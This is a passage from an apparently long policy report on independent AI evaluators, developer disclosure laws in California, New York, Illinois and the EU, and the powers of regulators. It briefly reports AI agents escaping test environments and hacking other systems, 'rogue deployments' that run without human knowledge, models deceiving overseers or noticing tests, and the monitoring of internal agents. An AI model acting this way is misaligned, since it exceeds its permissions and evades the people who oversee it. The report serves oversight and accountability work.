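| Legal authority for the scheme | None | Public |

### Ways to check the testers

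Publishing the rules for choosing trusted partners would be the easiest improvement. A bank with early access to a powerful model can look for holes in its software before criminals get the same tool, so being chosen as a partner has commercial value. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what a partner does. A small bank that officials turned down could then compare its case with the criteria. The threshold for covered models would remain secret, so publishing the criteria would do more to prevent favouritism in choosing partners than to prevent mistakes about which models are covered.

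To deal with mistakes, the Federation proposes that federally funded research centres check the evaluation standards as outside assessors. The agencies would still make the final decision. These centres are non-profit laboratories that do long-term work for the government, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers.

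The proposal would add some time and cost, which the Federation considers manageable. A bigger weakness is that the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work. The assessors would be independent of the developers but not of the agency whose standards they were checking. A centre funded mainly by another department would be a better choice, if one had the skills.

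Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes that independent reviewers work inside the companies, and Burnham has floated a similar idea. Such reviewers would see more than a visiting team could in 30 days. Governments would still have to decide what the reviewers could tell the public, and public disclosure is the weakest part of the existing arrangements.

Redacted summaries would help with that. For Heron, a one-page summary could give the version AISI tested, the number of days, the kind of access, the subjects, the number of attempts and any changes the developer made afterwards. It could describe the results in broad terms, for example "more capable than the previous model at finding software flaws". None of this would help an attacker much. Officials might remove embarrassing facts along with dangerous ones, so someone outside the testing body should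 read the full report and confirm that the summary is fair. The summary should appear on the day of release, even if the results have to wait.

Legislators can see material that the public can't, and they can respond by cutting a budget or changing the law. Confidential briefings would let them ask why the NSA had moved a threshold or why CAISSI had dropped a report. But they would need technical staff with clearance, and they couldn't explain their worries to voters. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall faced this problem after they learned in secret briefings that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records. In 2011 they warned publicly that people would be shocked by how the government was interpreting the law, but they couldn't say what it was doing until Edward Snowden leaked the details two years later.

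## How much can independent evaluators see, and who pays them?

Classification rules prevent government testers from disclosing much of what they find. Independent evaluators don't usually handle state secrets, and they can test any public model and publish the results. But they need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, and getting it usually requires signing a confidentiality agreement.

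### Who the evaluators are and where their money comes from

METR studies whether developers might lose control of their most capable AI agents. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model deceives the people overseeing it. In May 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic published that advice in the model's system card. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, builds tools for examining how models behave and why. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath and other benchmarks. University groups mostly test models that are already public.

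METR relies on donations. Its supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), foundations such as Pew and Packard, and Britain's AISI. It also has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It has taken no money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. By August 2026, donors had committed about $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. That is seven times the yearly budget of the American government's testing centre, although donors may spread the money over several years.

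Most evaluators work with much less. Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million in a 2025 call for evaluation research open to academics, non-profits and companies. Epoch AI accepts some money from companies and discloses it. For example, xAI paid for Epoch AI's test of Grok 4.

METR uses a lot of free computing from developers. It used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR did the work with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. It could have paid for the credits from its donations, but a university group with a $200,000 grant would have had to do a smaller study or ask the company under investigation for help. Donations also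 can't buy an evaluator access to a model that the developer hasn't released.

An article in Tech Policy Press argues that philanthropic money is too unpredictable and scarce to support enough evaluators. It proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, starting with money from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. An evaluator that published a harsh report on one company would then be less likely to lose its income. But the companies as a group might still prefer lenient evaluators, so the evaluators' independence would depend heavily on who awarded the grants.

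### What each kind of access can show

Suppose Heron completes 2 of 100 hacking tasks through its public interface. It may be bad at hacking, or its safeguards may be stopping it. If a version without safeguards completes 60 of the same tasks, the evaluator knows that Heron is good at hacking and that the public depends on the safeguards.

| Access | What an evaluator can conclude | What may still be wrong |
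|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What users can get from the product | A low score may reflect the model or its safeguards |
| Early access | The same, in time to affect the release | The developer may change the model before launch |
| Model without safeguards | What the model could do if the safeguards failed | The test doesn't measure how often they fail |
| Internal documents | Whether the developer's evidence supports its claims | The developer chooses which documents to hand over |
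| Staff interviews | How the developer uses and monitors the model | Staff may be mistaken or guarded |

Evaluators can also ask for a model's raw reasoning, the text it writes before answering, which sometimes shows that it has noticed a test. Deeper access, to the weights (the numbers that training produces), lets an evaluator retrain the model to look for abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argued in comments on draft EU rules that some serious risks can't be found by sending a model requests and reading its answers. It supported a draft that would let officials inspect the weights and the computers running the model, with every level of access the developer gives its own employees.

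Developers have described a narrower role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) wrote that, "where appropriate", outside assessments can confirm a company's safety claims and add expertise and independent methods. Under voluntary arrangements, the developer decides when an assessment is appropriate. An evaluator limited to checking the company's claims may also miss a danger the company never considered.

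Security is a fair reason for some caution, since each additional person with access could leak information. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and had later probed its infrastructure. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

METR relies mostly on developers' cooperation to evaluate models. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its evaluation reports, 12 of which it produced in partnership with developers. The other three cover models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose weights anyone can download. Open weights give outsiders deep access without the developer's permission, but only after release, and outsiders can't learn from the weights how the company uses its models internally.

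### A survey of sixteen employees

In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 already scored near the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so these could no longer show that it fell short of Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic said that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

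According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the survey questions, details of how it had followed up with staff, an internal review of the report, and some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up its research. METR's reviewers could also discuss these materials with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

The lowest probability that employees could choose in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 49% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. Staff read at the start that the survey would help rule a higher danger level in or out, and the key table covered abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might encourage reassuring answers.

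Five employees at first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but it didn't contact the others. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, although it received only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question about the threshold. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, which the public could not have discovered from the report.

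Fifteen clear answers are also too few to support much confidence. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers thought the model met the threshold, a random group of 15 would include none of them about 21% of the time.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but a reader who saw only that it agreed would miss most of what it had found. It agreed because its own tests had found no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate research, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of it doing so. Based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed.

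METR published two versions of its review in May. The second took account of two corrections it expected Anthropic to make, disclosing the unanswered question and describing the tool improvements as "modest". Those corrections would make the report more accurate but would not make the survey better evidence. METR's other recommendations, such as asking more people and letting them give any percentage, could help only the next survey. On 5 November, METR published a review of the same section of Anthropic's August report.

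Anthropic removed nothing from METR's May review, but it could have vetoed the whole review. It did let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants companies in future reviews to be able to remove only sensitive details.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read all five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of another document about Opus 4.6. Anthropic cited intellectual property as the reason for four of them. METR thought this was broadly fair, although one of the four contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. Anthropic cited public safety for the fifth, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR judged that publishing the passages would harm Anthropic somewhat and teach the public little,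 but that Anthropic could have released part of one with fairly little harm to itself.

METR's assessment of blacked-out passages is useful because readers can't judge those passages themselves. But METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have included other information that it had shared only in private correspondence. Readers can't see that something is missing if a company never puts it in the document, as they can when a passage is blacked out. The report containing the staff survey relied heavily on unpublished evidence, yet it had no blacked-out passages for METR to assess.

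Giving evaluators deep access can lead to larger changes than a corrected sentence. OpenAI extended the monitoring of its internal AI agents after a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks testing that monitoring in 2026.

### What evaluators agree to

A confidentiality agreement restricts more than the final report. METR has six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model may see its answers (METR, 2026). They refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. METR asks its staff to base any comments about developers on public information. Outside official communications, staff should also avoid sweeping remarks, such as that every company's models are still far from being able to do a certain task, because these could reveal something about unreleased models.

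These precautions are sensible, and developers would probably share less without them. But they often prevent the outsiders who know most about a new model from joining public debate about it. If Heron's developer exaggerates the model's safety in an interview, an evaluator who knows better may have to wait for an approved report before correcting the claim.

Some evaluators must let the developer review their work before publication. The developer can use this review to correct errors and protect secrets, but also to ask for softer wording or a delay. Earlier agreements required METR to submit certain reports for companies' approval. METR got better terms for its assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes those terms in unusual detail.

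Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and told it how staff used and monitored AI inside the company. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their secrets METR could publish, but they had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

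METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make these hard to shut down. The conclusion was unfavorable to the four companies, so the process let METR report at least some bad news.

But METR had made concessions to get the companies to take part. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave the exercise without the public knowing. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting when companies wanted to remove something. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which a regulator or a customer choosing a model would want.

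A reader commented beneath METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR largely concedes that it relies on these relationships, though it stands by its conclusions. Its openness makes the report easier to judge than one from an evaluator that kept quiet about the same fear of losing access.

The right to leave silently is the worst of these terms, because readers can't tell a company that left after seeing its private report from one that never joined. METR could mostly solve this by announcing the participants at the start. Some companies might refuse to join on those terms, but the public would at least know which companies had joined.

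Time limits also affect what evaluators can find. METR took nine weeks to review and publish its findings on the staff survey, and by then Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months. When METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it published its summary on launch day, 22 September 2026. An evaluator working towards a launch can influence the release decision, but if the developer provides the model late, the evaluator has to cut tests or publish after customers have started using the model. The four-company assessment avoided this problem because METR had not tied it to any release. METR conducted another assessment between August and October.

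In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, tried to set minimum conditions for such agreements. Under these conditions, an evaluator needs enough access to support the conclusion it intends to publish. Its pay should not depend on the result, because an evaluator that earned a bonus whenever Heron passed would have a reason to pass it. People with a conflict of interest, such as a researcher who owns shares in Heron's developer, should stay out of the work.

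These conditions are easy to defend, but the Forum can't force developers to accept them. A developer that dislikes one evaluator's terms can hire another with lower standards, unless customers or regulators refuse to accept the result. A fixed fee also doesn't remove the developer's influence if the developer can choose a different evaluator next year.

### Testing without an invitation

Outside researchers who test a public model on their own initiative don't have to let the developer edit their findings. However, they may need to get around the model's safeguards to study its safety, which the developer's terms of service often forbid. The developer can close their accounts halfway through a study, and they may worry that it will sue them.

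Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that speakers at an October 2024 workshop wanted better legal protection for third-party AI evaluation. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing law deals with testing software for security holes, so it may not protect someone who tests a model for discrimination or toxic answers. He also said that real examples of research abandoned out of fear would help the case for reform. Without such examples, it is hard to know how much research this fear has prevented.

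Campaigners have proposed a legal safe harbour that would protect researchers from lawsuits if they follow agreed rules. The rules might require researchers to act in good faith, avoid exposing other people's data and give the developer time to fix any problems they find. A developer could also promise not to close these researchers' accounts.

A researcher and a criminal may send a model the same thousand requests, which makes it hard for developers to tell them apart. Developers could approve researchers in advance, but they might then favour friendly ones. An independent body, such as a university consortium, could approve them instead. This would cost more and the body would sometimes make mistakes, but it would keep developers from choosing their own critics.

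Researchers also need somewhere to send their findings. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that people who find security flaws in ordinary software have rules about whom to tell and when. When he found flaws in AI models, he said, he wrote a paper and put it online. A flaw in one model can affect every company that has built a product on that model, and the researcher may not know which companies those are.

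*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed standard flaw reports, broader disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and a centre to pass reports to everyone affected. Suppose a researcher finds a phrase that makes Heron reveal people's home addresses. She files a report with the model version, the phrase, how often it worked and who could be harmed. While the developer checks the flaw and starts on a fix, the centre warns hospitals that use Heron and rival developers whose models may have the same weakness. The researcher publishes once the fix is ready or an agreed deadline has passed.

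Without the deadline, a developer could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by never finishing the fix. The centre would also hold a list of unfixed flaws, which hackers would want to steal. Developers would dispute some reports, because they may consider a biased or offensive answer acceptable. At the workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a similar scheme with a process for settling such disputes.

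### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside testing, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to work out how to designate some evaluators as "independent verification organizations", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants must propose their methods and show that they can assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing verifiers, taking into account conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity.

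A developer may pay a verifier at reasonable market rates, but the verifier can't accept terms that make payment depend on the result. It must also reach its conclusions free of the developer's control. This is a weaker standard than METR's, since METR takes no payment, but it lets verifiers stay in business without wealthy donors.

Each verifier must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and on any changes in funding that affect its independence. The law doesn't require the report to include findings about any particular model. A designated verifier could therefore meet its duties to the state without the public learning anything about Heron.

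SB 813 does not require developers to hire an independent verifier. Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework. An earlier draft gave developers a stronger reason to take part. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source.

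The presumption would have given developers a reason to look for the most lenient verifier, and a victim would have had to disprove a certificate the developer had paid for. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in court but not decisive. This is better for victims, but it gives developers less reason to hire a verifier at all.

The legislature also dropped a plan for the state to set standards for the tests. A draft that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed in July would have created a commission to set minimum standards and more demanding safety standards. Under the final law, the agency judges whether verifiers are qualified, but the verifiers propose their own benchmarks and methods. Two verifiers could therefore test Heron differently and reach different conclusions while both following the rules.

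AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors who check whether systems comply with California law. LegiPlex describes an earlier version of the bill, in which auditors had to enrol before doing audits and their fees paid for the register. BillTrack50 summarises a version that barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and let people report auditors' misconduct.

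The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the agency's costs under the July 2025 version of the bill at $5 million to $10 million a year. If auditors had to split the lower figure equally, each would pay $100,000 a year with 50 auditors, or $10,000 with 500. A large accounting firm could afford the higher fee more easily than a university group. A register meant to improve independence could therefore exclude some of the most independent evaluators unless the state subsidised it.

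The two laws have different purposes. An auditor on the register checks whether a system complies with state law, while a verifier has shown expertise in assessing AI risks more broadly. The same agency oversees both. Neither status means that the state endorses the models an auditor or verifier tests, and SB 813 explicitly rules out such an endorsement.

Few legislators opposed SB 813 by the end, and the Senate approved the final version by 37 votes to none. Within ten weeks of signing it, Governor Newsom was proposing to go much further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports that the Government Operations Agency, after consulting four outside experts, recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Newsom had already ordered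 agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405.

Compulsory testing would answer the main complaint about SB 813, that a developer with something to hide can decline to hire a verifier. But it would also mean that many developers needed a report and could shop around for a lenient verifier. In an experiment in India, pollution auditors reported more honestly when the factories they audited no longer chose and paid them. If California makes testing compulsory, it could reduce verifiers' temptation to be lenient by assigning them to developers and paying them from a common fund.

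## What does the law oblige developers to tell, and whom?

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the largest developers to publish how they manage their most serious risks. New York and Illinois have since copied most of the act. California does not yet require any developer to hire a verifier. The European Union's AI Act applies to many more developers, but most of the documents they write to comply with it go to officials.

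The table compares the four laws as of December 2026, when only the EU's and California's were in force. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's law takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

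| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | As California | As California |
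| Public documents | Summary of training data; sometimes summaries of the safety framework and model report | Safety framework; report on each new model | As California | As California, plus a redacted audit report |
| Documents for officials only | Technical documentation on request; full framework and model report | Regular summaries of risks from internal use | As California, plus an ownership statement every two years | As California, plus a yearly ownership statement |
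| What developers may withhold | From the public, sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken safeguards | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details, with a reason | As California | As California |
| Who checks | The Commission's AI Office | Attorney General | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Outside auditor whom the developer pays; Attorney General |
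| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As New York |

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the Californian law, which sets two tiers of disclosure. A company that trains a frontier model but has annual revenue of $500 million or less has to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Companies with more revenue also have to publish a safety framework and summarise their tests for catastrophic risk. A start-up with a large computing budget but little revenue could therefore release a model as capable as Heron without publishing any safety results.

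All three states define catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property, because a model helped with a weapon, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaped control. If Heron's medical advice injured 200 patients one at a time in different hospitals, the developer would not have to mention that risk in its framework. It would not have to report on bias or energy use either.

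The European duties apply from a much lower threshold. A developer of any general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation for officials and publish a summary of the model's training data, though developers of most open-source models can skip the documentation. The summary names the main datasets and the most heavily used websites. This is more than most companies disclosed before, but a reader still can't tell from it whether a particular benchmark question was in the data.

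The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it and reduce its risks. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but both must still comply with the Act.

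### A framework on its way to the reader

Suppose Heron's developer earns enough that Californian law requires it to have a framework. Its safety team has to describe ten things in the framework, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does in response, and how it uses outside assessors. The team writes that Heron will need stronger safeguards if novices using it can complete more than half the steps of a certain laboratory protocol.

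The company's lawyers may then cut whatever they judge necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of information they cut and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. The company then publishes the framework on its website, and no official has to read or approve it.

The company must publish a summary of Heron's risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement by launch day. It can do this in a section of the system card. Hospitals and journalists may therefore first see the results on the day Heron goes on sale.

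Suppose the novices complete 54% of the steps. The company could add the safeguards it promised, or it could raise the threshold to 60%, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The text seems to allow it to release Heron in the meantime. If the justification were honest, the Attorney General would struggle to find a violation. Critics could at least compare the two versions and see that the threshold had moved, which they can't do with the NSA's classified one.

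Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers need the state's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule. Both states exempt the summaries from their public records laws, so the public does not see them.

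Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that these summaries may become a formality because companies have to file them even when nothing has changed. A routine filing still has some value, since a company that knowingly leaves out a danger may have made a false statement to the state. But someone in the emergency office needs the time and expertise to notice the omission.

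In Europe, Heron's developer would instead report under the Code, sending the AI Office its full framework and, normally by launch, a model report. The report explains why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable and how it got the model to perform at its best in tests. It also includes at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the company can't pick only flattering examples. If Heron fails on 2% of tasks, five samples have only about a 10% chance of including a failure, but the AI Office can ask for more.

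The company publishes a summary of the model report only to the extent that the public needs it to assess or reduce systemic risks. Officials in Brussels may therefore know far more about Heron than officials in Sacramento, but most readers, including Europeans, will probably learn more from the Californian documents.

### Trust but verify

California's SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. He also commissioned a group of experts, who produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Legislators then left out of SB 53 provisions including a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down completely, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. They also removed the Attorney General's power to write detailed rules. The state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's definitions.

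The experts' report called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning. If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is a way to collect evidence in the meantime. Companies have much of the expertise, so they design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check those disclosures.

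The history of benchmarks supports this caution. If California had written a passing score on SWE-bench Verified into law in 2025, it would have needed a new law by February 2026, when OpenAI abandoned the test.

The law's main weakness is that developers write the standard they are held to. A company breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, so it risks a fine mainly when its promises are precise. Suppose one developer promises to add safeguards if novices complete half the protocol, and another promises to "consider" safeguards if the risk becomes severe. If both release models that score 54% without doing anything more, only the first has clearly broken its promise. Stelling and colleagues found plenty of vague wording before SB 53 took effect, and the law gives companies another reason to keep it.

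New York has tried to limit this. Developers there will have to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while California requires only that they describe their approach. New York's new office can also make rules. Ziosi and colleagues treat the level of detail as one of the choices California still has to make as it carries out SB 53.

The state also has weak means of checking what developers report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) complains that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group was arguing against adopting SB 53 nationally, but the law's text largely supports its complaint. SB 53 gives officials no right to inspect a model or read the test logs behind a published summary. The Attorney General could get the logs by suing, but would first need a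 reason to sue. In Bovens's terms, the state can impose consequences but has few ways to question developers.

California's fines are also small. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the highest Californian fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of that revenue, while the European maximum would be $600 million. Bad publicity from a Californian lawsuit might cost the company more than the fine.

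The people who understand these rules are also a small group. After working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers joined the emergency office that receives developers' summaries, another joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers joined OpenAI. State staff will often be checking the work of former colleagues. These moves aren't evidence of capture, and the emergency office needs people with this expertise.

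### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois has gone further on checking developers. Under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, large developers will need a yearly outside audit from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from transparency to verification.

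The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including the passages that the developer removed from its public documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any important failures, and assesses how the developer supervises its own compliance. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

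The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. It also prepares the redacted copy of the report, which it has to publish within 30 days and send to the state. Officials may see no more than the public does. Under a late version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, they could request access to the report, but only with the developer's redactions.

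A weak framework also weakens the audit. An auditor checks whether Heron's developer kept its promises and met the law's other requirements, not whether Heron is safe. A company that promised only to "consider" safeguards could pass by showing minutes of a meeting where it discussed them. But an audit would catch a company that promised to test every model and skipped one, which outsiders might never discover under SB 53.

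### California's proposals

In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended state-set standards and compulsory testing, which would need new legislation. The standards would apply to all AI companies. Companies would also have to report more incidents and have a verified plan for shutting down their models. In an emergency, the state could order a shutdown. This would bring back, in a stronger form, a provision that legislators had dropped with SB 1047.

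The Governor of California also announced a proposed power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Companies would have to disclose more about how far they have automated their research. The internal-use summaries might already contain some of this, but only where a company has assessed the automation as a catastrophic risk, and the public can't read them.

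A state limit would solve the problem of the moving threshold. If California set the limit at 50%, Heron's 54% would exceed it regardless of the company's framework. But the state would have to choose the right protocol and number, and revise both as models and tests changed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

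California could avoid part of this difficulty by setting standards for how companies test and leaving the pass marks for later. It could require companies to test a version of the model without safeguards, say how many attempts they made, and compare the results with those of human experts. Such rules would go out of date more slowly than a pass mark on a particular benchmark, and would make companies' results easier to compare.

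The proposal to cover "all AI companies" is harder to defend. SB 53's drafters deliberately exempted smaller companies that are not at the frontier, and a ten-person firm that adapts another company's model could spend much of its budget on testing. The state may intend lighter standards for such firms. In December, legislators opened their new session with bills on recursive self-improvement and independent oversight of frontier developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), but none had passed.

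### Staff who report their employer

A company's own staff are the most likely to notice when a framework is vague or a summary leaves something out. SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague able to deal with the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

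Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They have to update the person who made a report every month and show the reports to their officers and directors every quarter, except anyone a report accuses. An employee who loses her job can sue, and if she shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

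These protections are fairly strong, but few people get them because they cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

Suppose an engineer who trains Heron but has no safety role discovers that the published summary omits the worst biology result. Under SB 53, California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a suspected breach of the law. But if the company's framework was so vague that the company broke no rule, she may have no protection for warning the state about the danger itself. SB 53's special protections also don't cover contractors, or a safety researcher who goes to a journalist or an independent evaluator. It is fair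 to call the protection an illusion for most staff outside the safety team, though the word is too strong for what the safety team gets.

Illinois has adopted nearly the same rules. New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, but the state's general labour law is broader than California's and protects former employees and contractors who report a serious danger to public health or safety. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office also runs a confidential channel for them.

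From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an anonymised yearly summary of reports from covered employees. Even a count would help show whether employees use the channel, though a low number could mean either that companies are behaving well or that their staff are afraid to report.

### What officials can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models without waiting for a whistleblower. It can demand documents, test the models itself or through independent experts, and restrict their sale. It can also fine a company for refusing access or supplying misleading information.

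The first cases may show how this works. Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

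Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market. The exemption is meant to let researchers study dangerous behaviour before a product exists. But it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and lawyers could argue for years about whether that includes an agent that starts in a laboratory and ends up in another company's computers. If the exemption applies, officials may have the least power over models before release, when outsiders also know the least about them.

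The inquiry could also discourage candour. Both companies had disclosed the incidents, and a competitor with similar incidents might conclude that it should keep quiet about them. The Commission could reduce this risk by lowering fines for voluntary disclosure and raising them for concealment.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using a much older power, its authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CBS News, it wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation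 could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

The FTC doesn't need an AI law to examine whether a company's claims about its models are true. If Heron's system card misleads customers about its safeguards, the card may be deceptive even though the company published it voluntarily. FTC investigators, unlike readers of the card, can also ask for the internal records that would show this. But a company that publishes nothing makes fewer claims for the FTC to test, so this power works best alongside a duty to publish.

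The public may learn little from either inquiry for some time. The FTC generally keeps the documents it collects confidential while it investigates, and the AI Act requires European officials to protect trade secrets. Outsiders usually see the evidence only if the authority brings a case or announces a settlement, and then they see only part of it.

### Congress and the states

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 2026, when Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) described how California, New York and Illinois had prepared for one. Their laws let developers meet some state duties by following an equivalent federal standard. In California and New York, this applies only to incident reports. Illinois would accept federal rules in place of its whole act, but only if they included comparable outside audits.

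Some federal proposals would instead override state laws. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would block for three years state and local rules on developing AI models. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. Newsweek notes that the draft could conflict with California's proposed testing requirements.

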